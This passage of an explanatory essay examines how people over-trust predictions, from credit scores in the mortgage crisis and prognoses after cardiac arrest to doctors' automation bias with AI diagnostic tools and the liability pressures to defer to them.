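For 2006 loans, refitting the model removed 10.4 points of the original 25.5-point gap, and allowing for house prices removed another 9.0, leaving 6.1. That remainder is not a clean estimate of the effect of reliance. Refitting hides part of the effect, because the newer data already include loans from lenders who had stopped screening. But the remainder also includes anything else the model left out, such as house-price effects it could not learn from earlier years.

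Loans from 2001 to 2004 give a better estimate of the error caused by relying on hard information, because house prices were not yet falling in the two years after each loan. Models refitted every year still underpredicted defaults on these loans by roughly 20–30%, or about three to four percentage points. Subtracting the placebo test's error of about one point, as a rough allowance for ordinary instability, leaves two or three points. Reliance on hard information therefore probably made the models seriously miscalibrated before the crisis, but house prices and outdated data seem to have contributed more to their collapse in 2006.

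Even two or three points could be too high. Elul's *Securitization and Mortgage Default* (2015) compared loans that lenders sold to private securitizers with similar loans that they kept. Among prime mortgages, the sold loans did worse, and those with adjustable rates had a 30% higher rate of serious payment trouble than the ones lenders kept. Subprime loans, the kind that Rajan and colleagues studied, did not show this pattern in the main estimates. However, a lender that stops interviewing applicants because it expects to sell most of its loans will also know less about the ones it keeps. Its sold and unsold loans could then be equally bad, so comparing them could miss the effect.

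This deference differs from the complacency of people watching a machine, because investors and lenders had practical reasons for it. Investors relied on the score partly because it was one of the few facts about a borrower that they could verify, and lenders stopped interviewing borrowers because interviews no longer paid. Nobody had to believe that the score was always right. People over-trusted it when they applied default rates from the years of careful screening to loans that lenders had barely screened. Standard & Poor's corrected its own model only in November 2007, when it raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

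### Credit scores in mortgage lending today

The Dodd-Frank Act tried to restore lenders' incentives by requiring either the firms that turn mortgages into securities or the original lenders to keep a 5% stake in the mortgages. In the example of the 100 applicants, a lender that kept 5% of every loan still wouldn't conduct interviews, because they would cost $50,000 and save it only $37,500. Some contracts give lenders a stronger incentive by requiring them to buy back loans that default soon after the sale, but this does little to discourage loans that will fail later.

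Mortgage lending has also become more automated. Kiefer and Mayock describe how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began in 2016 and 2017 to accept some loans without a new appraisal, relying instead on an earlier appraisal or a computer's estimate of the home's value. In 2019, regulators raised the loan size above which banks must obtain a full appraisal from $250,000 to $400,000. Both changes removed a step where a person might have noticed something that wasn't in the data.

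In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that the two companies would let lenders use a competing credit score, VantageScore 4.0. That November, Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that go through its automated underwriting software. The software now assesses these borrowers on their whole file, including their credit history. This removes an arbitrary line between nearly identical applicants, but the decision still depends on information that a computer can record.

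## Predictions of death or disability after cardiac arrest

When doctors withdraw life support because a patient is predicted not to recover, they may never learn that the prediction was wrong, because the patient dies either way. Lenders who relied on credit scores, by contrast, learned within a few years how wrong their default models were, because borrowers stopped paying.

After doctors or paramedics restart a patient's heart, the patient often remains in a coma because the brain has gone without oxygen. Over the next few days, doctors use examinations, scans and electrical tests to predict how well the brain will recover. If they expect the patient never to wake up, or to live with severe disability, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the prediction counts as correct when the patient then dies.

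*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes the case of Hans, a 62-year-old who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest and whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family withdraw life support, which may be highly reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

### How a predictor that is 90% right gets a perfect record

Suppose doctors predict a poor outcome for 100 patients, ten of whom would recover with continued care. If the doctors withdraw life support from all 100, nobody recovers, and the predictor's record shows 100 correct predictions instead of 90. A predictor that was right about only 50 would have the same record. The 3/n rule doesn't help here, because nobody can observe the errors. If the doctors withdrew life support from a random half of the patients, about five would recover and the predictor would appear to be 95% right.

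*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* covers 69 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment between 2022 and 2026 because of a poor neurological prognosis. Of these, 68 died in the hospital and one was transferred. Because treatment was withdrawn, these figures would look much the same whether the predictions were excellent or poor.

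Jailing a harmless defendant hides a bail judge's mistake by leaving her prediction untested, but withdrawing life support produces a death that seems to confirm the prediction. Researchers who fit a model to these deaths will conclude that patients with the same test results always die, and doctors who use the model will have more reason to withdraw treatment. Doctors also learn from their own patients, so seeing many such deaths over a career can make them too pessimistic.

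### Estimates of avoidable deaths

In 2016 Jonathan Elmer and his colleagues estimated how many patients die because doctors withdraw life support too early. They used records from a North American resuscitation trial that ran from 2007 to 2009. Of the 4,265 patients who were still alive an hour after reaching hospital, doctors withdrew life support from 919 within about three days because of a poor neurological prognosis. These patients accounted for a third of all the deaths.

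The researchers matched nearly all of them with patients of similar age, medical history and type of cardiac arrest whose doctors had not withdrawn treatment that early. A quarter of the matched patients left hospital alive, and 16% could at least walk unaided. If these rates held across the United States, about 2,300 people a year would die avoidably, including nearly 1,500 who might have recovered enough to walk unaided.

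The estimate could be too high, because the researchers had no detailed results from neurological examinations, and the patients whose doctors stopped treatment early may have had worse brain injuries than their matches. It could also be too low, because doctors later withdrew life support from some of the matched patients. A later study of 2,688 patients at 24 hospitals, *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, reached a similar result, estimating that 19% of the patients whose treatment ended early would otherwise have had a good outcome.

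Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, used specialists' estimates instead of matching patients. Thirty-eight experts reviewed 1,431 deaths at one centre between 2010 and 2022. Three or four of them examined each case, including the brain scans, and separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

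| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert gave this estimate | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The paper's main finding is that for 64% of the patients, at least one expert saw at least a 1% chance of recovery. This does not mean that 64% would probably have recovered. "Recovery" also included being conscious but dependent on other people. The researchers included 564 patients who had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, because doctors may have held back some treatments.

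The experts may have been too pessimistic, since they knew that the patients had died and had trained in a field where withdrawing life support hides mistaken predictions. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, who typically rated these patients' chances of recovery at over 50%. This shows that the experts can recognize a patient with good prospects, but not that they can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

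### What the guidelines ask doctors to do

Guidelines try to prevent these errors by making doctors wait and by requiring several tests to agree. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, describe the procedure that two European medical societies published in 2020. Doctors wait at least 72 hours and make sure that sedatives and muscle relaxants are not causing the symptoms. If the patient is still unconscious and responds to pain with abnormal movements at most, they look for six signs:

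- the pupils do not react to light and the eyes do not blink when touched;
- electrical signals from a nerve in the wrist do not reach the surface of the brain on either side;
- an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, shows very little activity or only bursts of it;
- the blood contains a high level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release;
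- the patient has prolonged muscle jerks in the first three days;
- a brain scan shows widespread damage.

A poor outcome is "likely" only if at least two of the signs are present. Otherwise, doctors should keep observing the patient and test again. More recent guidelines keep the same general approach. Resuscitation Council UK, which bases its advice on the 2025 European guidelines, recommends combining examination, electrical tests, blood tests and imaging. The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines list prognostic factors but give no step-by-step procedure, according to *Post-Cardiac Arrest*, from the medical newsletter PulmCCM.

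Doctors don't always follow this advice. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most American patients die without the recommended tests and before anyone can reliably estimate their prognosis. At the German hospital described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was unclear.

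Waiting and repeating tests should reduce mistakes, but won't reveal those that remain. Blinding the treating doctors to a test result can reveal them, because the result then can't influence the decision to withdraw treatment, and researchers can compare it with what happens to the patient. Blinding is hard to arrange when doctors need the result to care for the patient, and other tests may still lead them to withdraw treatment.

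Blinding can also make a comparison between treatments fairer. In the clinical trial described in *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, the doctor who makes the prognosis doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no specific advice about withdrawing life support. But if the treating team can still act on the prognosis, no one can tell from the patient's death whether the prognosis was right.

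### Testing predictions where doctors keep treating patients

Doctors in South Korea and parts of Italy rarely withdraw life support, so their patients provide a much fairer test of predictions. Youn and colleagues applied the European procedure to 660 Korean patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day. Within six months, 108 of them made a good recovery, and the procedure had not predicted a poor outcome for any of those 108. It identified 58% of the patients who did badly and classified the rest as uncertain.

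Single tests were less reliable. A computed tomography (CT) scan of the brain suggested a poor outcome for nine of the 99 scanned patients who later recovered, and the blood test did so for three of 56.

*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee et al., 2025) used the same Korean registry and an Italian one. None of the 413 patients in these registries with two or more of the signs made a good recovery. By the 3/n rule, the chance of a good recovery for such a patient is probably below about 0.7%. This is strong evidence for the guidelines, although even Korean and Italian doctors may treat patients less intensively if they think the case is hopeless.

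Lagebrant and colleagues then compared these patients with 497 patients in two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support after the 72-hour wait, typically around the sixth day. Only 303 of the 497 had two or more signs on record. The researchers matched as many of the 497 as they could with similar Korean or Italian patients. Among the matched patients, 18% of the Koreans and 26% of the Italians made a good recovery, compared with at most one patient in the group whose life support was withdrawn.

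The paper's abstract applies the 18–26% to patients with an unclear prognosis, but its tables show that these are shares of all the matched patients. Nobody with two or more signs recovered, so the recovery rate among patients with fewer than two signs was higher, at about 37% in Korea and 46% in Italy. Some of these patients had been given fewer than two of the tests, so missing information may explain part of the uncertainty about them.

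Another comparison in the same paper gives reason for caution. When the researchers matched trial and registry patients without regard to withdrawal, 31–32% made a good recovery in both groups. The researchers estimate that about 88 of the 497 patients would have recovered with continued care, which would have raised the good recovery rate across the trials by about three percentage points. Differences in hospital care could easily hide a gap that small, so the estimate may still be right. But the patients' doctors may have known something about the 497 that the records didn't capture.

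*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who had been in a coma for at least three days. The study excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A third of the remaining patients had a good outcome after a year. First-week results were available for 86 patients who had been given at least two of four tests.

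| Bad results in the first week | Patients | Good outcome after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 24 (45%) |
| One | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Two or more | 15 | 1 (7%) |

The one patient who recovered despite two bad results had a poor EEG and absent reflexes in the first week, but no bad results by the second. At that point, 16 patients had two or more bad results, and none recovered. The numbers are too small to establish an error rate, but they support repeating the tests, especially since Goetze and colleagues note that most withdrawals happen between the third and tenth days.

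Excluding the patients whose doctors withdrew treatment could have biased these results. Goetze and colleagues checked 39 such patients and found that their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly under continued care. This suggests few of them would have recovered, but this inference relies on the tests whose accuracy is in question.

### The clinicians' reply

Doctors who withdraw life support can point out that most of their predictions are right. At one hospital, some patients remained on life support despite poor test results. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that long-term follow-up of these patients found no unexpected late recoveries. The Korean and Italian evidence supports the same conclusion for patients with two or more signs.

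A rule of never withdrawing treatment would also do harm. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that if doctors had kept treating the 303 patients with two or more signs, none would have made a good recovery and 69 would have survived with severe disability. Their families would have faced months of uncertainty, and the patients would have occupied intensive care beds that others needed. If doctors had kept treating all 497 patients, the study estimates that 85–88 would have made a good recovery and 61–95 would have survived with severe disability, a state that many would not have wanted.

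Patients' wishes matter in decisions to stop treatment, as do their chances of recovery. Treatment ended early for 303 of 552 patients in the *German Cardiac Arrest Registry (G-CAR)*, and the patient's presumed wishes were the main reason in 28% of those cases. Elmer and colleagues accept that a family's decision to stop can be ethical even when recovery is possible.

But families need an accurate estimate to make that decision. Someone who would refuse treatment if there were no chance of recovery might want it to continue for a one-in-ten chance. The evidence justifies telling families that a good recovery is very unlikely only when a patient has two or more signs after the recommended wait. Withdrawing treatment probably causes the most avoidable deaths among patients with fewer signs.

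### How a harmful model can seem to improve

Similar problems can arise wherever doctors use a prediction to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients and still rank them by risk as well as it did before doctors used it, or better.

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The prediction comes from a model based on how fast the tumour is growing, because patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most from it.

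Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and these invented numbers survive for six months:

| Tumour | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die. But the difference between the two groups is now larger, so the model's AUC, the usual measure of how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

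The proof covers a simple case. Before the model arrives, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. The model divides patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature, and the hospital then treats only one group. The mix of patients stays the same, and both good and bad outcomes remain possible in each group. If the hospital treats the group with the better prognosis, and treatment doesn't lower either group's chance of a good outcome, the AUC cannot fall. The policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was before the hospital adopted it.

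A rising AUC doesn't always mean harm. If the hospital had previously treated no one and radiotherapy helped the patients the hospital now selected, the AUC would rise because those patients were living longer. A useful model can also seem to get worse. If doctors use a model to give a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, fewer of them will have heart attacks and the AUC will fall, so a hospital might abandon a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

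A calibration check would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it, the new policy has not changed any group's chance of survival. Each group either gets the same treatment as before or is unaffected by the change in treatment.

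Calibration offers less protection after cardiac arrest, because doctors were already withdrawing life support when researchers collected much of the data. A model fitted to those records might predict almost no chance of recovery for some patients, and it would stay calibrated as long as doctors kept withdrawing their treatment. Its calibration would show that the model had changed nothing, but the old practice could still have been harmful. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply here, because doctors had continued treatment for some patients and ended it for others.

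van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring what happens to patients instead of relying on a model's accuracy. The best test, they argue, is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and then compares how their patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would count the 20 extra deaths as harm, whereas the AUC treats them as successful predictions.

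## Doctors' use of AI that reads scans and suggests diagnoses

A radiologist can check an AI's opinion against the scan and disagree, whereas a doctor who withdraws life support may never learn whether the prognosis was right. But in experiments, doctors have accepted many wrong answers from AI even with the evidence in front of them, and fear of lawsuits gives them another reason to agree with it.

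### Ten right answers, then twelve wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists put each mammogram in a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which built up a track record for the AI, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

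| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were wrong more often than right about mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

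Ten right answers in a row are weak evidence that an AI is reliable, because one that was wrong 26% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing them. The radiologists may also have assumed that someone had already tested the system. The study can't show how much the opening run of right answers added to their trust, because every radiologist saw it.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use. The error rate greatly affects the total harm. If inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions just as readily in practice, they would choose the right category for about 62% of mammograms with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and for 78.5% with one that was wrong 2% of the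 time. But rarer errors are not necessarily easier to catch. In the gauge experiment, people watching a steady program did no better when it failed less often.

The study also did not test radiologists working without AI suggestions. The figures of around 80% include any help from the correct suggestions, so the gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm from the wrong ones.

### What doctors would have done without the AI

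Taib and colleagues made that comparison in an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases, with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically detected 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt to mean that there was no cancer, much as the students in the simulated cockpit missed events that their computer aid didn't flag. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen cases with an unusually high share of AI errors.

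Experts may find an AI's false alarms easier to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, on some brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Only nine readers took part, but Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how worrying a mammogram was.

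A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently, so counting every such match as over-reliance can overstate the AI's influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors diagnose simulated patients in 260 spoken consultations, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56% of the time if the doctor could see it and 39% of the time if the doctor couldn't. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

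The assistant also helped doctors find the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of help and harm with a real AI system. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the AI's estimates on screen, and their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

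One kind of DNA test needs tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. They report those 38 cases, 7% of the 560 estimates, as the rate of automation bias.

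The AI therefore made the estimates more accurate on average, but the changes that mattered for the DNA test did slightly more harm than good, though the difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, since experts sometimes judge the same case differently the second time, as the fingerprint examiners did. Rosbach and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happened because they had no second round without the AI. Their 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram figures because it is a share of all the estimates, including those on which the AI was right.

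For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. The time limit didn't change how often they made harmful changes, but it raised their average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points. Over the whole experiment, they gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, which would be sensible if the two were about equally accurate.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Doctors in these studies didn't find out whether they had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which they did. A total of 223 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was in fact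 meaningless, and both groups of patients responded identically.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, but the doctors' average ratings were about 70 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

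The doctors' choices helped to hide the AI's error. At these rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the first group got the drug. A doctor who counted recoveries without separating treated patients from untreated ones would conclude that the AI was right. This is a self-fulfilling prediction like those in the previous section, except that here the doctor had all the information needed to detect the error.

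Doctors did not have this excuse in the second experiment. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the "highly sensitive" patients recovered as often as the others. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the correct answer for both was zero.

These results don't show that the doctors trusted the classification because it came from an AI. Neither experiment compared the AI with another source, and the researchers had found the same pattern in members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based. People also tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI might have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease and hadn't heard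 whether anyone had validated the system, but they argue that the doctors' beliefs about the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they saw.

### Advice from chatbots

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, found that a chatbot's errors could still mislead doctors trained to use AI. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

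Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

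The way a chatbot presents its answer may affect how often doctors follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same answer 25–31% of the time, and those who saw its step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the first one 63–80% of the time.

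This is surprising, since a list of alternatives ought to remind doctors that the first answer may be wrong. Part of the difference may be because GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format, and some errors may have been more convincing than others. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were also the most accurate overall, 12 percentage points above those who worked alone.

Advice from people can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

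Doctors can also benefit too little from accurate AI. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked GPT-4 the wrong questions. A hospital that warns its doctors only about over-reliance could make this problem worse.

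### Trials in which AI helped

The largest trials of AI in medical imaging have had good results. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists reading each one. Sánchez summarizes the trial's findings.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
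| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial was not designed to show whether AI support saved lives or led to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that radiologists were finding easy cancers and overlooking dangerous ones.

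These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong suggestions. If a radiologist in the trial missed a cancer because the AI had missed it, that miss already counts against the AI in the table. Radiologists may well have relied on the AI too much in some cases, but correct prompts were common enough to outweigh the harm. Dratsch and Taib measured what happens when the AI is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

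Sánchez suggests that AI helped in screening because it marked a particular spot, which a doctor can check just by looking. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check, because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the older finding that people over-rely more on machines whose answers are hard to verify. The explanation doesn't cover abnormalities the AI fails to mark, because the doctor then has no particular spot to check.

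A good trial is evidence only about the system it tested. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate those rates.

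### Detection when the software is off

During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the live video of the bowel. Doctors look mainly for adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The standard measure of their performance is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. In a randomized trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, the software raised that share from 40% to 55%. In another trial, by Wang and colleagues, the software raised it from 20% to 29%.

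*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

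The main weakness is that the colonoscopies were not randomly assigned. The patients who had unaided examinations after the software arrived may have differed from the earlier patients, and detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Allowing for chance, the estimated fall also ranges widely, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

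Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to prompts, in which case they might recover quickly once they knew they had to work alone. Three months of data can't distinguish lost skill from reduced care. Researchers who studied long-term use of such software elsewhere reported that detection had not declined and found no evidence of lost skill, though they agreed that only large, long-term studies could settle the question.

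Some people may think the loss of unaided skill matters little if the software finds more adenomas overall. Suppose the software raises the adenoma detection rate by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers the rate by six points when it is off. A hospital would then have a higher overall detection rate if it used the software in more than about 30–40% of its colonoscopies. These figures come from different countries and different doctors, so this estimate is rough.

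It also leaves out the doctor's role as a check on the software. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. A doctor who searches less carefully will miss more of the growths the software fails to mark, and the hospital would not see this in a rising detection rate.

### Why agreeing with the AI is safer for the doctor

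A radiologist who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have a harder time in court than one who never had AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain and one who had missed lung cancer. These are the results for the brain bleed:

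| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect". If so, even doctors who know the system's limits have to worry that jurors won't. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had overruled it. Likewise, jurors in the fingerprint experiments gave a match less weight once the examiner admitted that he might be wrong.

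Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group. About 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand.

Some legal scholars had feared the opposite problem, that doctors would reject useful AI advice because the law favours standard treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views mattered because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one,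 and the patient's doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept its advice than to reject it. Among the Americans, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.45 for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting its advice got similar ratings. No group rated accepting the advice significantly less reasonable than rejecting it. The differences are modest, but they give a doctor who wants to avoid blame a reason to follow the AI when it recommends the standard dose, and no reason to resist it when it recommends the unusual one.

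That can be bad for patients. Suppose a stroke patient's scan looks clear to the radiologist but the AI reports bleeding. A drug that dissolves clots might prevent lasting disability, but it is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. Suppose that in 100 such disagreements the AI is right five times, and that the drug would seriously harm those five patients and save one in ten of the other 95 from disability. If the radiologist always overrules the AI, the drug harms five patients, but if she always defers to it, nine or ten are left with a disability the drug would have prevented. It is therefore better for patients if she trusts her own reading.

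Suppose that every harmed patient sues, and that juries decide as the mock jurors did. She would lose three or four cases by overruling the AI. She would lose fewer by deferring, as long as juries sided with less than about 38% of the untreated patients. The real share would probably be much lower, because nobody could tell which of the 95 the drug would have saved, and the file would show that she had heeded a warning. These numbers are invented, apart from the mock jurors' 72.9%, but the example shows how a radiologist can protect herself by deferring to a warning that is wrong 95% of the time.

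In less urgent cases, deferring to the AI usually means ordering another scan or a biopsy. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Baird adds that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

Nobody has shown how much this pressure changes what doctors do. Sánchez calls the idea that AI leads to more defensive testing an untested hypothesis. The mock jurors read a short description, whereas real jurors hear from experts on both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

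Patients in England have begun to bring negligence claims against the National Health Service in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. American courts have set few precedents for such cases. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, Bettelheim reports. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose data on their products' performance.

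Such a shield would be fair to doctors who could not have spotted the AI's error. But if it protected only doctors who followed the AI, it would widen the gap between the legal risks of deferring and disagreeing. To avoid that, it would also have to protect doctors who overruled the AI for good reasons and turned out to be wrong. Disclosing performance data might help more directly, since the mock jurors became more lenient once they knew how often the AI was wrong.

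## General-purpose AI systems as advisors

A hospital can judge software that reads mammograms by testing it on mammograms, since the software does nothing else. General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about law, medicine, accounting and almost anything else. They can also work as agents, carrying out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions. An institution that relies on such a system has to decide how well the system's record on some tasks predicts its performance on others.

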